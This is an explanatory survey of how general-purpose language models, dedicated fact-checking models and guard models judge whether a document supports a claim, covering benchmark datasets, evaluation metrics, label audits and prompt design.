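# Language models as zero-shot fact-checkers, compared with models trained for fact-checking and for safety judgements

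## What a fact-checking model is asked to decide

Fact-checking against a document means deciding whether a given text supports a given statement. This has become a routine need because large language models, when writing answers and summaries, sometimes produce fluent sentences that have no basis in the material they were given, an error researchers call hallucination. A person can catch these errors by reading the source, but doing so takes many comparisons. *MiniCheck* (2024), a paper that introduced a family of small checking models, cites biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 separate facts. Checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons, so developers use another model to do the checking.

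That second model can be a general one, such as GPT or Claude, which receives the document, the statement and a question about them. It can also be a much smaller model trained only for this task, or a guard model, which mainly flags harmful content but may also flag unsupported statements. To compare these models fairly, we need to define precisely the judgement they all make. Researchers call it grounding, faithfulness, attribution or factual consistency, and they have not always meant the same thing by these terms.

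### Document, claim and label

Each test item has a document D, a claim c and a label y. The claim is a single statement, usually one sentence. Human readers set the label to 1 if D supports c and 0 if it does not. A checker is a function M that takes D and c and returns a verdict M(D, c) ∈ {0, 1}, which is correct if it equals y. *MiniCheck* defines the task this way, as does *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the home page of LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark for such checkers. If a claim comes with several documents, it counts as supported when at least one of them supports it.

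*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a document D supports a claim c if an ordinary reader would agree to the sentence "According to D, c". The test allows inference, so a document that gives George Harrison's birth date and an album's release date supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out, even if it never states his age. The claim must also make sense by itself. A reader can't judge "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is and when this was.

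Some cases are hard to decide under this test. Suppose a document lists the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films and the claim gives the total for the trilogy. The reader has to add the times and know that these three films make up the trilogy. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, count such reliance on outside knowledge among four sources of ambiguity in fact-checking data.

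*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024), a paper on IBM's guard model of that name, gives a clearer example. The document in the example describes *Eat*, a 1964 film by Andy Warhol. It says that Jonas Mekas first showed the film on July 16, 1964, at a New York gallery, and that Mekas was born on December 24, 1922. The claim reads, "The film Eat was first shown by Jonas Mekas on December 24, 1922". (The original continues with the gallery's name and address, both correct.) The label is 0. The claim has the right film, person and event, but it gives Mekas's birth date as the date of the screening.

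### Why matching words is not enough

All thirteen words of that claim, counting numbers as words, occur in the document, so a measure of shared words would give it a perfect score. The correct version, with July 16, 1964 as the date, would get the same score. The measure would also give a low score to "Mekas premiered Warhol's picture in mid-1964", which the document fully supports although the two share few words.

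Trained models can learn the same shortcut. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) describes it as the assumption that a text implies any sentence made of its own words, and gives the counterexample that "the lawyer saw the actor" does not imply "the actor saw the lawyer". *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) tested models of the time on a set of such counterexamples, called HANS. According to *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), versions of the language model BERT that had performed alike on an ordinary test scored anywhere from 5% to 55% on the word-overlap counterexamples, where guessing would get 50%. These models are long out of date, and their scores don't show how current models would perform, but the counterexamples are still a good reason to test a checker on more than easy examples.

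Overlap measures are still used. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared several automatic methods with human labels on 900 answers to general-knowledge questions. One method was ROUGE-L, which scores two texts by the longest sequence of words they share. Even with the most favourable cut-off, it missed 83 of the 153 Mistral-7B answers that the annotator had marked wrong. The annotator judged whether answers were true, so the result bears only indirectly on grounding.

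To check a claim correctly, a model has to look at which facts go together. IBM's documentation includes the reasoning that a later Granite Guardian model wrote for the film claim. The model picked out the two relevant sentences, matched the showing to July 1964 and the 1922 date to Mekas's birth, and marked "on December 24, 1922" as the error. The rest of the claim was supported, but a claim counts as supported only if every part of it is supported.

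Longer sentences make this harder. *MiniCheck* gives the example of a summary sentence containing four facts, in which airlines call weather and labour problems beyond their control and experts disagree. In the source interview, the expert accepts the excuse about weather but rejects the one about labour. One of the four facts is therefore unsupported, which makes the whole sentence unsupported.

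### Support is not truth

The film claim is both unsupported and false, but a claim can be one without the other. If the document had misprinted the year of the showing as 1946, a claim that repeated 1946 would be supported but false. The claim that a Pittsburgh-born artist made *Eat* is true but unsupported, because the document doesn't mention Pittsburgh. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the reliability of the source to a separate measure.

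Valjakka and colleagues put the difference in symbols. They write R ⊨ c when the reference text R gives sufficient evidence for a claim c, and R ⊨ ¬c when R contradicts c. An answer fails the support question if it contains any claim for which R ⊨ c does not hold. It fails the truth question only if it contains a claim for which R ⊨ ¬c holds or a specific statement that is false. Both questions give the same result for a correct answer with nothing added, a wrong answer, and a correct answer with a false detail added. They give different results when a correct answer adds a true detail that R lacks, as in the Pittsburgh example.

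The distinction between support and truth matters in practice because the wording of the prompt affects which of the two a model judges. The same study gave models a prompt about support and then a prompt about truth, and compared both sets of verdicts with human labels for truth. On 300 answers written by Llama-3-8B, GPT-5.4 flagged 110 factually correct answers under the support prompt and only 20 under the truth prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 27 and 17. The references were very short, so many of GPT-5.4's 110 flags may have been correct under the support prompt, and Claude may have been judging truth even under that prompt. These counts don't show which model was better at checking support, because nobody collected human labels for support on these answers.

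In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence that models confuse whether an answer matches a reference with whether it is true. They asked models to grade answers strictly against a reference answer that they had replaced with a wrong one. A model that follows the instruction should accept an answer that matches the wrong reference. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Qwen-3-30B dropped from 98.6% to 49.3%, but the version that reasons before answering dropped only to 85.2%. Random replacements are often absurd, so this is a harsher test than an ordinary outdated document. Still, a general-purpose model's own knowledge can interfere with a grounding check, though the problem looks much smaller in the stronger reasoning models.

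### Contradicted or merely absent

A document can fail to support a claim by contradicting it, as with the date in the film example, or by not mentioning what it asserts, as with Pittsburgh. Natural language inference, the older task of deciding whether one text follows from another, has separate labels for these cases, "contradiction" for the first and "neutral" for the second, and uses "entailment" for support.

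Most grounding benchmarks merge contradiction and neutral into a single "unsupported" label. *MiniCheck* does so because contradictions are rare in its data. Seo and colleagues do it so that they can use datasets with three labels alongside datasets with two. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of news summaries, does it because when the summarizers of the time added something that was not in the article, it was usually false. That reason is weaker now, since many of the additions that models flagged in the experiment by Valjakka and colleagues were true.

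Merging contradicted and unmentioned sentences into one category makes sense if the goal is to have every sentence backed by the source. An editor would still want to tell them apart, since a contradicted sentence needs correcting and an unmentioned one may only need a citation. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes a system that keeps this distinction. It compares a claim with many passages of the document, takes the highest probability of support from any passage, and subtracts the highest probability of contradiction. A score near 1 means support, a score near −1 means contradiction, and a score near 0 usually means that the document doesn't address the claim.

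### Three kinds of judge

A general-purpose model has been trained to follow all kinds of instructions but not specifically to check facts, so the prompt has to explain the task. The prompt in *MiniCheck* contains the document, the claim, a definition of a consistent claim as one whose information is all supported by the document, and an instruction to answer "yes" or "no". This is called zero-shot use because the prompt contains no worked examples. In few-shot use, the prompt also includes some worked examples, such as the nine used in the tests by Seo and colleagues. Neither method changes the model itself.

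A dedicated checker is an existing model that has been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on labelled examples. The best model in *MiniCheck* has 770 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and was trained on about 35,000 pairs of documents and claims. It takes a document and a claim and returns a score between 0 and 1. By default, a score above 0.5 counts as "supported".

Guard models are also fine-tuned, but to flag risks in user prompts and model responses. The well-known Llama Guard and ShieldGemma detect harmful content. Granite Guardian also includes groundedness among its risks, along with violence, profanity and others. It outputs "yes" when a risk is present, so the correct output for the film claim is "yes", while the correct reply to the *MiniCheck* prompt is "no". Anyone comparing the two must flip one set of answers.

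"Zero-shot" also has a second meaning, which can cause confusion. LLM-AggreFact describes all the systems on its leaderboard as zero-shot, including the fine-tuned ones, because nobody adjusted the cut-off score separately for each dataset. A model trained on thousands of fact-checking examples can still be zero-shot in this sense.

### Two meanings of "alignment"

In work on fact-checking, alignment can mean agreement between two texts, and the dedicated checker AlignScore is named for this sense. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), AlignScore's training data includes pairs of texts labelled "aligned", "contradict" or "neutral". To score a long text, AlignScore splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens (words or pieces of words) and compares each sentence of the text being checked with every chunk. It then averages the sentences'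 best scores.

In AI safety, alignment means how far a model's behaviour conforms to human values, intentions or safety rules. This is separate from the ability to check facts, so a model that refuses every dangerous request can still misread the dates in the film document, and AlignScore can read them correctly although it has no safety rules to conform to.

*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector on ten "alignment failures", including jailbreaks, power seeking and hallucination, which it defines as a claim that the given source does not support. Part of its hallucination data comes from LLM-AggreFact. Because the paper groups hallucination with alignment failures, a score for checking claims against a source counts as an alignment result, but it is not evidence that training a model to be safe makes it better at checking claims.

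### Scoring a judge

In a hypothetical set of 100 claims, 80 are supported and 20 are not. Judge A labels every claim "supported". Judge B makes mistakes on both kinds of claim but can tell them apart to some degree.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, accepted (TP) | 80 | 60 |
| Supported, rejected (FN) | 0 | 20 |
| Unsupported, rejected (TN) | 0 | 15 |
| Unsupported, accepted (FP) | 20 | 5 |
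| Accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 75% |
| Macro F1 | 44% | 69% |

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, puts the useless judge first. Balanced accuracy corrects this by giving the two kinds of claim equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

Judge A accepts 100% of the supported claims and rejects 0% of the unsupported ones, so its average is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Laban and colleagues chose this metric because the share of supported items ranged from about 6% to 91% across their datasets, so the same plain accuracy score would have meant something different in each.

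Macro F1, which Seo and colleagues use, deals with the same imbalance in another way. F1 for one label combines how many items with that label the judge finds and how often it is right when it gives that label. The macro version averages the F1 scores of the two labels:

F1 for "supported" = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 for "unsupported" = 2TN / (2TN + FN + FP)

Judge A gets 89% on the first and 0% on the second, so a paper that reports F1 for a single label should say which one. Macro F1 still depends on the mix of claims. If the test had equal numbers of both kinds of claim and Judge B still got 75% of each kind right, its macro F1 would rise from 69% to 75%, but its balanced accuracy would not change.

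Both metrics require a yes-or-no verdict. Many judges produce a score first, and AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC) measures how well those scores rank the claims. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one, with ties counting as half. The example has 80 × 20 = 1,600 such pairs, so a judge that ordered 1,440 of them correctly would have an AUC of 0.90. Judge A gives every claim the same score, so its AUC is 0.50.

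A detector with a good AUC can still give bad verdicts if its cut-off is in the wrong place. The detector that Guo and colleagues tested reached a median AUC of 0.886 across 31 benchmarks, but they advise fitting its cut-off on ten labelled items before relying on its decisions. An AUC also cannot be converted into a balanced accuracy. Padhi and colleagues report an AUC of 0.854 for Granite Guardian on hallucination benchmarks, and *MiniCheck* reports a balanced accuracy of 74.7% for its best model, so those two figures alone do not show which is the better checker.

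## The test claims, their labels and how far to trust a score

LLM-AggreFact combines eleven existing datasets of documents and claims that people had labelled. *MiniCheck* introduced it in 2024 with ten datasets, and the maintainers later added RAGTruth, which now supplies more than half of the 29,320 test claims. Language models wrote almost all of the claims while summarizing a text or answering a question. Only WiCE uses claims written by people, which are sentences from Wikipedia. The benchmark leaves out datasets with deliberately planted errors, which differ from the errors that models make on their own.

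*GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson's (2026) report on a commercial checker they sell, gives the number of supported and unsupported claims in each dataset. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) lists the systems that wrote the claims.

| Dataset | Grounding documents | Claims | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | News articles | Summaries by BART, T5 and PEGASUS | 501 | 57 |
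| AggreFact-XSum | News articles | One-sentence summaries by similar models | 285 | 273 |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | Interviews | Summaries by GPT-3.5, Vicuna and WizardLM | 554 | 172 |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | City council meetings | Summaries by the same models | 622 | 150 |
| WiCE | Web pages cited in Wikipedia | Wikipedia sentences | 111 | 247 |
| REVEAL | Wikipedia paragraphs | Reasoning steps by Flan-PaLM and others | 400 | 1,310 |
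| ClaimVerify | Web pages cited in the answer | Answers by AI search engines such as Bing Chat | 789 | 299 |
| FactCheck-GPT | Text retrieved for each fact | Single facts from ChatGPT's answers | 376 | 1,190 |
| ExpertQA | Cited or retrieved web text | Answers by GPT-4 and Bing Chat to experts' questions | 2,971 | 731 |
| LFQA | Documents found by people or models, or picked at random | Answers by WebGPT, GPT-3.5 and Alpaca | 1,121 | 790 |
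| RAGTruth | News, passages for questions, Yelp data | Summaries and answers by six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 | 15,102 | 1,269 |
| Total | | | 22,832 | 6,488 |

The average document has about 100 words in FactCheck-GPT and more than 1,800 in ClaimVerify. The share of unsupported claims ranges from 8% in RAGTruth to 77% in REVEAL. In AggreFact-CNN each claim is a whole summary of about three sentences, because nobody had labelled the sentences separately. Some of the original datasets had a separate label for partly supported claims, but LLM-AggreFact counts these claims as unsupported.

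The models that wrote these claims all date from 2023 or earlier. A high score shows that a checker can catch those models' errors, but current models may make errors that are harder to spot.

### Why a one-point gap can be noise

The leaderboard computes balanced accuracy on each dataset and averages the eleven results equally, so WiCE, with 358 claims, counts as much as RAGTruth, with 16,371. This keeps RAGTruth from dominating the score, but it also makes the score depend heavily on a few small groups of claims. Each of the 57 unsupported claims in AggreFact-CNN is worth 1/(11 × 2 × 57) of the score, or 0.08 points, which is about 265 times as much as a supported claim in RAGTruth (0.0003 points).

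Hobbs and Hinson's checker combines three models. It caught 33 of those 57 claims, while one of the three models alone caught 21. Those 12 extra claims, out of 29,320, added 0.96 points to the overall average.

A different sample of similar claims would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how much. For balanced accuracy on one dataset it is

SE = ½ × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ ]

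where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of supported and unsupported claims, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of each that the checker gets right. About 95% of the time, a score falls within two standard errors of the value that an endless supply of such claims would give.

For a checker that gets 75% of both supported and unsupported claims right on every test set, the standard error is 0.6 points on RAGTruth, 2.5 on WiCE and 3.0 on AggreFact-CNN. The standard error of the overall average is the square root of the sum of the eleven squared standard errors, divided by 11. This comes to 0.53 points, so the average is uncertain by about one point either way. Hobbs and Hinson got the same margin by resampling their checker's actual verdicts: its average was 79.51%, with a 95% interval from 78.47% to 80.53%. AggreFact-CNN and WiCE hold only 3% of the claims, but by the formula they account for 45% of the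 average's variance (its squared standard error), and adding more RAGTruth claims would barely reduce it.

The gap between two models' average scores includes the error in each average. If two such checkers made their mistakes independently, the gap would be uncertain by about 1.5 points. Real checkers often get the same claims wrong, which reduces that uncertainty. Hobbs and Hinson's checker and one of its own component models differed by 1.66 points, give or take about 0.9. Two unrelated models probably share fewer mistakes than that pair, so a one-point gap between them can easily be due to chance.

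In November 2026 the five best published systems on the leaderboard scored between 78.5% and 79.5%. The leaderboard gives no confidence intervals, so readers can't tell which system is really better. The margins of error are probably wider than the formula gives, because it treats claims as independent when many are sentences from the same answer about the same document. The test labels are also public, so any of the systems may have been trained on them.

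### An audit of the labels

These calculations assume that the labels are right. The maintainers of LLM-AggreFact describe them as the work of expert annotators, but Seo and colleagues found that many did not hold up. They sampled claims from the eleven datasets and from three others: SciFact, which has scientific claims, Hover, whose claims combine several facts, and CoverBench, which includes tables and other complex formats. Then they narrowed the sample down in stages:

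1. A language model read each claim without its document and discarded any that was too vague to check. A second filter discarded claims copied almost word for word from the document. Together they removed about 45% of the examples. After balancing the labels and removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,749 left.
2. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every claim and explained their reasoning. On 40% of the examples, at least one of them disagreed with the human label.
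3. GPT-4o-mini graded the explanations behind those disagreements on three points: whether they covered the whole claim, whether they fitted the verdict, and whether each step was sound. Only 344 examples had an explanation that passed on all three.
4. Two of the researchers read each of the 344, with the document, the claim and the model's explanation in front of them. They decided whether the reasoning was correct and whether any point was debatable. One example took about four minutes.
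5. The two readers agreed on only 52.4% of the examples at first, so the team went back over 171 of them to rule out slips.

If both readers found nothing debatable and agreed on whether the model's reasoning was correct, they counted the original label as wrong when the reasoning was correct (117 examples) and the model as wrong when it was incorrect (68 examples). The other 159 examples were ambiguous, so the researchers put them in a separate set called GrayFacts. They corrected the wrong labels, and the remaining 1,590 examples became ClearFacts.

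The most common kind of ambiguity, at 38% of GrayFacts, was contextual. In these cases the document omits something or only hints at it, for instance by giving a surname where the claim has the full name. Another 30% was linguistic. In one example, a betting company's spokesperson calls an offensive tweet a joke and adds that "no offense was meant", and the claim is that the company apologized. Another 20% required outside knowledge, such as which Spanish letter matches a phonetic symbol. Numerical ambiguity (10%) involves differences in precision, such as 1000.3 in the document and 1000 in the claim.

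The audit changed the ranking of nine models. The MiniCheck tested here is a later version with 7 billion parameters, and the two R1 models are versions of Qwen and Llama trained on the output of a reasoning model. None of the models was given worked examples, although such examples improved the scores of most general-purpose models in a separate test. The table gives macro F1, with ranks in brackets.

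| Model | Before the audit | ClearFacts | GrayFacts, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 (6) | 81.2 (6) | 7.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.7 (7) | 79.5 (7) | 10.6 |
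| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 (8) | 78.1 (8) | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9) | 67.2 (9) | 13.5 |

MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth, but part of that fall could be due to chance. With about 1,600 claims, scores in the low eighties are uncertain by roughly two points, and MiniCheck trails the two R1 models by 1.7 and 0.5 points. Its position relative to o1 changed much more, from 0.7 points ahead to 4.2 points behind.

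A model's rank also depends on which datasets are included. On the LLM-AggreFact claims alone, MiniCheck still ranked second of the nine models after the audit, scoring 86.7 against 88.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 85.4 for o1, although its lead over o1 had shrunk from 4.3 points to 1.3. Its overall rank is lower partly because it is weaker on Hover and CoverBench, where claims take several steps of reasoning to check.

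### Does the audit favour language models?

People checked a label only if at least one of four language models had disagreed with it, so wrong labels that all four models agreed with stayed wrong. Every correction therefore moved a label towards the verdict of at least one of these models, which probably raised the scores of general-purpose models whether or not the corrections were right.

Removing the ambiguous claims had a similar effect. A claim could enter GrayFacts only if a model had rejected its label, which partly explains the low scores there. Seo and colleagues instead suspect that the scores are low because the source datasets label ambiguous cases in different ways. On GrayFacts, o1 scored 9.4 and MiniCheck 30.9, so removing these claims helped o1 more. The readers also saw the model's argument before deciding, and their instructions encouraged them to ask ChatGPT for help but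 not to trust it fully.

As precautions, the researchers left the four models that had flagged the examples out of the ranking and changed a label only when both readers agreed and saw nothing debatable. The readers also found 68 model errors, so they did not simply accept what the models had written. There is little sign that the audit favoured relatives of the four models. The two Claude models and the plain Qwen model, which come from other companies, gained 10 to 12 points, about as much as two of the relatives, o1 and the larger Llama model. The audit could still favour habits that all general-purpose models share. To test for that, people would need to read a random sample of the claims on which every model agreed with the label.

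About 16% of the 1,749 examples were mislabelled or ambiguous. Seo and colleagues warn against applying that figure to the original datasets, because they had filtered and rebalanced the claims first. They accept that the examples nobody inspected may contain more errors, although their preliminary checks suggested few.

### The ceiling on ExpertQA

*MiniCheck* reports that GPT-4 scored 59.2% on ExpertQA and the best model scored 60.0%. In November 2026, the six systems with the highest averages on the leaderboard scored between 59.0% and 60.6% on the same test. Over the same period, the best score on WiCE rose from 80.4% to at least 87.1%. ExpertQA has 3,702 test claims, so its margin of error is about two points, which is too small to explain why capable models keep scoring only about ten points above chance.

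The labels come from *ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023), for which 484 specialists in 32 fields wrote questions from their own work. Six systems answered the questions, and each specialist judged whether the evidence supported each sentence of the answers to their own questions. When the researchers rechecked the answers to 120 questions in two fields, they agreed with more than 85% of the labels on most of the properties the specialists had rated.

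However, some of the evidence came as links to web pages, while a checker sees only the text stored with the claim. Godbole and Jia cite earlier work that found that such differences between what people and checkers see are a major source of apparent errors. This mismatch could explain the ceiling, but they did not test that explanation on ExpertQA.

Vague claims are a less likely explanation. Many sentences in ExpertQA make little sense alone, such as "It can improve the driver's visibility, safety, and parking ability", and the first filter in the audit rejected 63 of 100 sampled claims. But in *MiniCheck*, GPT-4's score rose only from 59.2% to 60.1% after it rewrote the claims to stand alone, changing 47% of them.

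Most of the models that Seo and colleagues tested without worked examples did far better on the ExpertQA claims in ClearFacts. Qwen2.5 32B reached a macro F1 of 75.7, MiniCheck 78.8, o1 83.8 and o3-mini 84.4. The change of metric does not explain the difference, because a checker that got 60% of each kind of claim right on that sample would have a macro F1 of about 58.

The audit's changes could explain nearly all of the difference in scores. The sample began with 100 ExpertQA claims, half of them unsupported. The researchers removed 14 as ambiguous and changed at least seven others from unsupported to supported, leaving 57 supported and 29 unsupported. Suppose a model gets 69 of these 86 claims right, or 80%. If it disagreed with the original labels on all 21 removed or changed claims, it would have got only 62 of the original 100 right.

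The objection about selection also applies most strongly to those 21 claims, since people reviewed them only because a language model had disputed their labels. o3-mini was one of the models that disputed labels, which gives it an unfair advantage here. With 86 claims, the margin of error is about eight points, too wide to rank most of these models. The audit does make it likely that disputed labels cause much of the ceiling, so a score near 60% on ExpertQA is weak evidence that a checker is poor. Current models might still not reach 80% on all 3,702 claims if someone relabelled them, because the sample left out most of the vague ones.

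### Equal scores, different errors

Two checkers with the same balanced accuracy can make different mistakes. On ExpertQA's validation claims, which are separate from the test claims, Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4 Turbo scored 60.8% and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck 60.0%. GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones, while MiniCheck accepted 53% and rejected 67%.

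Godbole and Jia also compared which claims the two models flagged as unsupported, dividing the number flagged by both by the number flagged by at least one. Although the models' overall averages were about a point apart, this overlap was below 50% on five of 14 datasets (counting RAGTruth as four). A developer studying errors would therefore often see different sentences depending on which model they used. Some of this disagreement may come from bad labels or ambiguous claims, since the analysis assumed that the human labels were accurate.

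The differences also distort estimates of how often a system makes things up. On the interview summaries in TofuEval-MediaSum, the best summarizer had errors in 18.6% of its sentences, according to human labels. The lowest error rate for any summarizer was 6.3% when GPT-4 Turbo did the checking and 29.7% when a small MiniCheck model did, though both checkers had a balanced accuracy of about 69%.

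Newer models with similar scores can also make different errors. Hobbs and Hinson separately tested two of the models inside their checker on a sample of 2,992 claims and got balanced accuracies of 78.7% and 79.6%. The first model accepted 89.5% of supported claims and caught 67.8% of unsupported ones, while the second accepted 79.7% and caught 79.5%. Switching from the first to the second would roughly double the false alarms on supported claims and cut missed errors by more than a third.

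## Asking a general-purpose model whether a claim is supported

Checking a chatbot's answer with a general-purpose model takes six steps. The developer splits the answer into claims, rewords any claim that doesn't make sense on its own, and chooses the documents to check each claim against. Then the developer writes a prompt, turns the model's reply into a verdict and, if a claim was checked against several documents, combines the verdicts.

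Suppose a chatbot has written, "Andy Warhol made *Eat* in 1964. Jonas Mekas gave it its first showing that July." The document is the text about the film from the earlier example.

### Splitting the answer into claims

The simplest choice is to treat each sentence as one claim, as *MiniCheck* does. Many earlier systems split sentences into atomic facts, each making a single point. The second sentence about *Eat* would become two facts, that Mekas gave the first showing and that it took place in July 1964.

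Splitting claims further into individual facts brought no clear benefit in *MiniCheck*. GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose from 75.3% to 75.6% on the ten datasets that then made up LLM-AggreFact. Changes for seven smaller checkers ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2. Claims typically contained two to four facts, so splitting them also required two to four times as many checks.

Splitting sentences into separate facts can even lower accuracy. If a checker accepts 95% of supported statements and rejects 75% of unsupported ones, whatever their length, its balanced accuracy on whole sentences is 85%. Now suppose that every sentence is split into three facts, that an unsupported sentence has one unsupported fact, and that the checker's mistakes are independent. A sentence passes only if the checker accepts all three facts, so it accepts 0.95³ = 86% of supported sentences and rejects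 1 − 0.25 × 0.95² = 77% of unsupported ones. Balanced accuracy falls to 82% because each extra fact is another chance of a false alarm. Splitting improves accuracy only if the checker is enough better at judging single facts to offset this.

Splitting a claim into parts may make it easier to check when the claim is long. Of the 68 model errors that Seo and colleagues confirmed in their audit, 47% came from overlooking a detail of the claim, which splitting should prevent. Another 37% came from misreading the evidence. Newer models may also split claims themselves. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes a system that checks claims by searching the web, and notes that the system's model, Qwen3, often broke a claim into parts while reasoning without being prompted to.

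Atomic facts also help an editor see which part of a sentence is wrong, and they make better search queries when the documents still need to be found.

### Making each claim stand alone

In the example, "it" and "that July" are unclear without the first sentence. A developer could reword the second claim as "Jonas Mekas gave Andy Warhol's *Eat* its first showing in July 1964", or give a language model the preceding sentences and have it reword the claim. Researchers call this step decontextualization.

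Rewording claims to add missing context did not change GPT-4's average in *MiniCheck*, which stayed at 75.3%, even though it altered between 11% and 57% of the claims in each of seven datasets. The model can probably get the missing context from the document. For example, one claim about a city council meeting is "It also includes recommendations for future budget planning", and a model that has the record of the meeting can often guess what "it" is. A search engine doesn't have that record, so rewording matters more when the claim is also used as a search query.

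Context may matter more in conversation. *TRILOGUE* (Chun, Aristombayeva and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of podcast-style dialogues in English, Russian and Kazakh, which language models generated from news articles. A small fine-tuned model was tested on detecting false claims in the English dialogues without any evidence. Its F1 score for false claims was 72.3 when given only the claim and 80.3 when given the whole dialogue. Some of that gain may come from the other speaker's objections, which hint that a claim is false without clarifying it.

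### Choosing the documents

The document to check a claim against is the summarized text for a summary, or the cited page for an answer with citations. Otherwise the developer has to search for one, and a failed search will make a true claim look unsupported.

When a document is long, there is also the choice of whether to give the model all of it or only the relevant passages. In *TRILOGUE*, a fine-tuned model that received the three sentences sharing the most distinctive words with the claim did almost as well as one that received the correct evidence (a macro F1 of 89.2 against 89.3 in English, and 81.2 against 83.0 in Kazakh). But this search covered only one news article, already known to be the right one, and picking passages from a whole collection is harder.

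### Writing the prompt

The main choice in the prompt is how strictly to define support, and Seo and colleagues used two definitions. Under their zero-shot prompt, borrowed from the earlier fact-checking system SAFE, a document supports a claim if it "strongly" implies it, even without stating it explicitly. Under their few-shot prompt, a claim fails if any of its information is missing from the document, and the model must use only the document. A claim that gives a person's full name where the document has only a surname could pass under the first definition and fail under the second.

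Both prompts have the model reason step by step before it answers. This seems to matter a great deal for small reasoning models. When Putta and colleagues turned off Qwen3-4B's reasoning at every stage of their system, accuracy on 100 claims fell from 75% to 54%. In *HalluGuard*, Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) trained a version of the same model to check claims, and its score on LLM-AggreFact fell from 75.7% to 67.6% without reasoning. However, an 8-billion-parameter model that Seo and colleagues trained to answer both with and without reasoning did equally well either way, so the only benefit of the written reasoning was that people could inspect it.

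A prompt that suits one model may not suit another. Putta and colleagues wrote their prompts for Qwen3, and accuracy on the 100 claims was 76% with Qwen3-32B but 67% with OpenAI's o4-mini. They attribute the gap to the prompts, although with so few claims some of it could be chance.

### Turning the reply into a verdict

If the model answers "yes" or "no", the developer only has to read the word. If it distinguishes contradicted claims from unmentioned ones, both count as unsupported. Some services also report how likely the model was to produce each word, which allows a graded score:

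p = P("yes") / [P("yes") + P("no")]

According to *MiniCheck*, small changes to the usual cut-off of 0.5 have little effect, because most checkers give scores close to 0 or 1. When a model reasons first, its reasoning usually determines the answer before the final word is written, which pushes p even closer to 0 or 1. A developer can test how firm such a verdict is by running the same check several times and counting how often the answer is "yes".

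Models sometimes reply in the wrong format. Bergeron and colleagues required a structured reply with a classification and a justification, and counted any deviation as an error. Under their prompt, the very small model Qwen3-0.6B averaged 35.0% on LLM-AggreFact and 14.9% on RAGTruth. A model that replied in the right format but misunderstood the documents would score near 50%, about the same as random guessing, so most of these errors were probably formatting errors.

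### Combining several documents

If a claim c has documents D₁ to Dₙ, one supporting document is enough, so the developer takes the highest verdict:

verdict(c) = max { M(D₁, c), …, M(Dₙ, c) }

This rule makes sense when most of the documents are irrelevant search results, but it gives the checker more chances to accept a claim wrongly. If a checker wrongly accepts an unsupported claim 5% of the time for each document, and its mistakes on different documents are independent, checking five documents raises the risk to 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%. A developer with many documents per claim may therefore want a higher cut-off.

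The rule also ignores disagreement, so a claim that one document supports and four contradict still passes. And it fails when the evidence is split between documents. If the two dates in the George Harrison example came from separate documents, neither document alone would support the claim about his age. Putting both documents into a single prompt solves this. *MiniCheck* didn't need to do so for any of its datasets, but it also says that those datasets don't test reasoning across documents.

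### Accuracy by model size

Bergeron and colleagues compiled zero-shot scores on the eleven datasets currently in LLM-AggreFact. They ran the Qwen3 models themselves, with reasoning turned on, and took the other results from the public leaderboard.

| Model | Parameters | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 75.1% |
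| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 74.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 billion | 73.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 77.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 123 billion | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | undisclosed | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 75.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | undisclosed | 77.2% |

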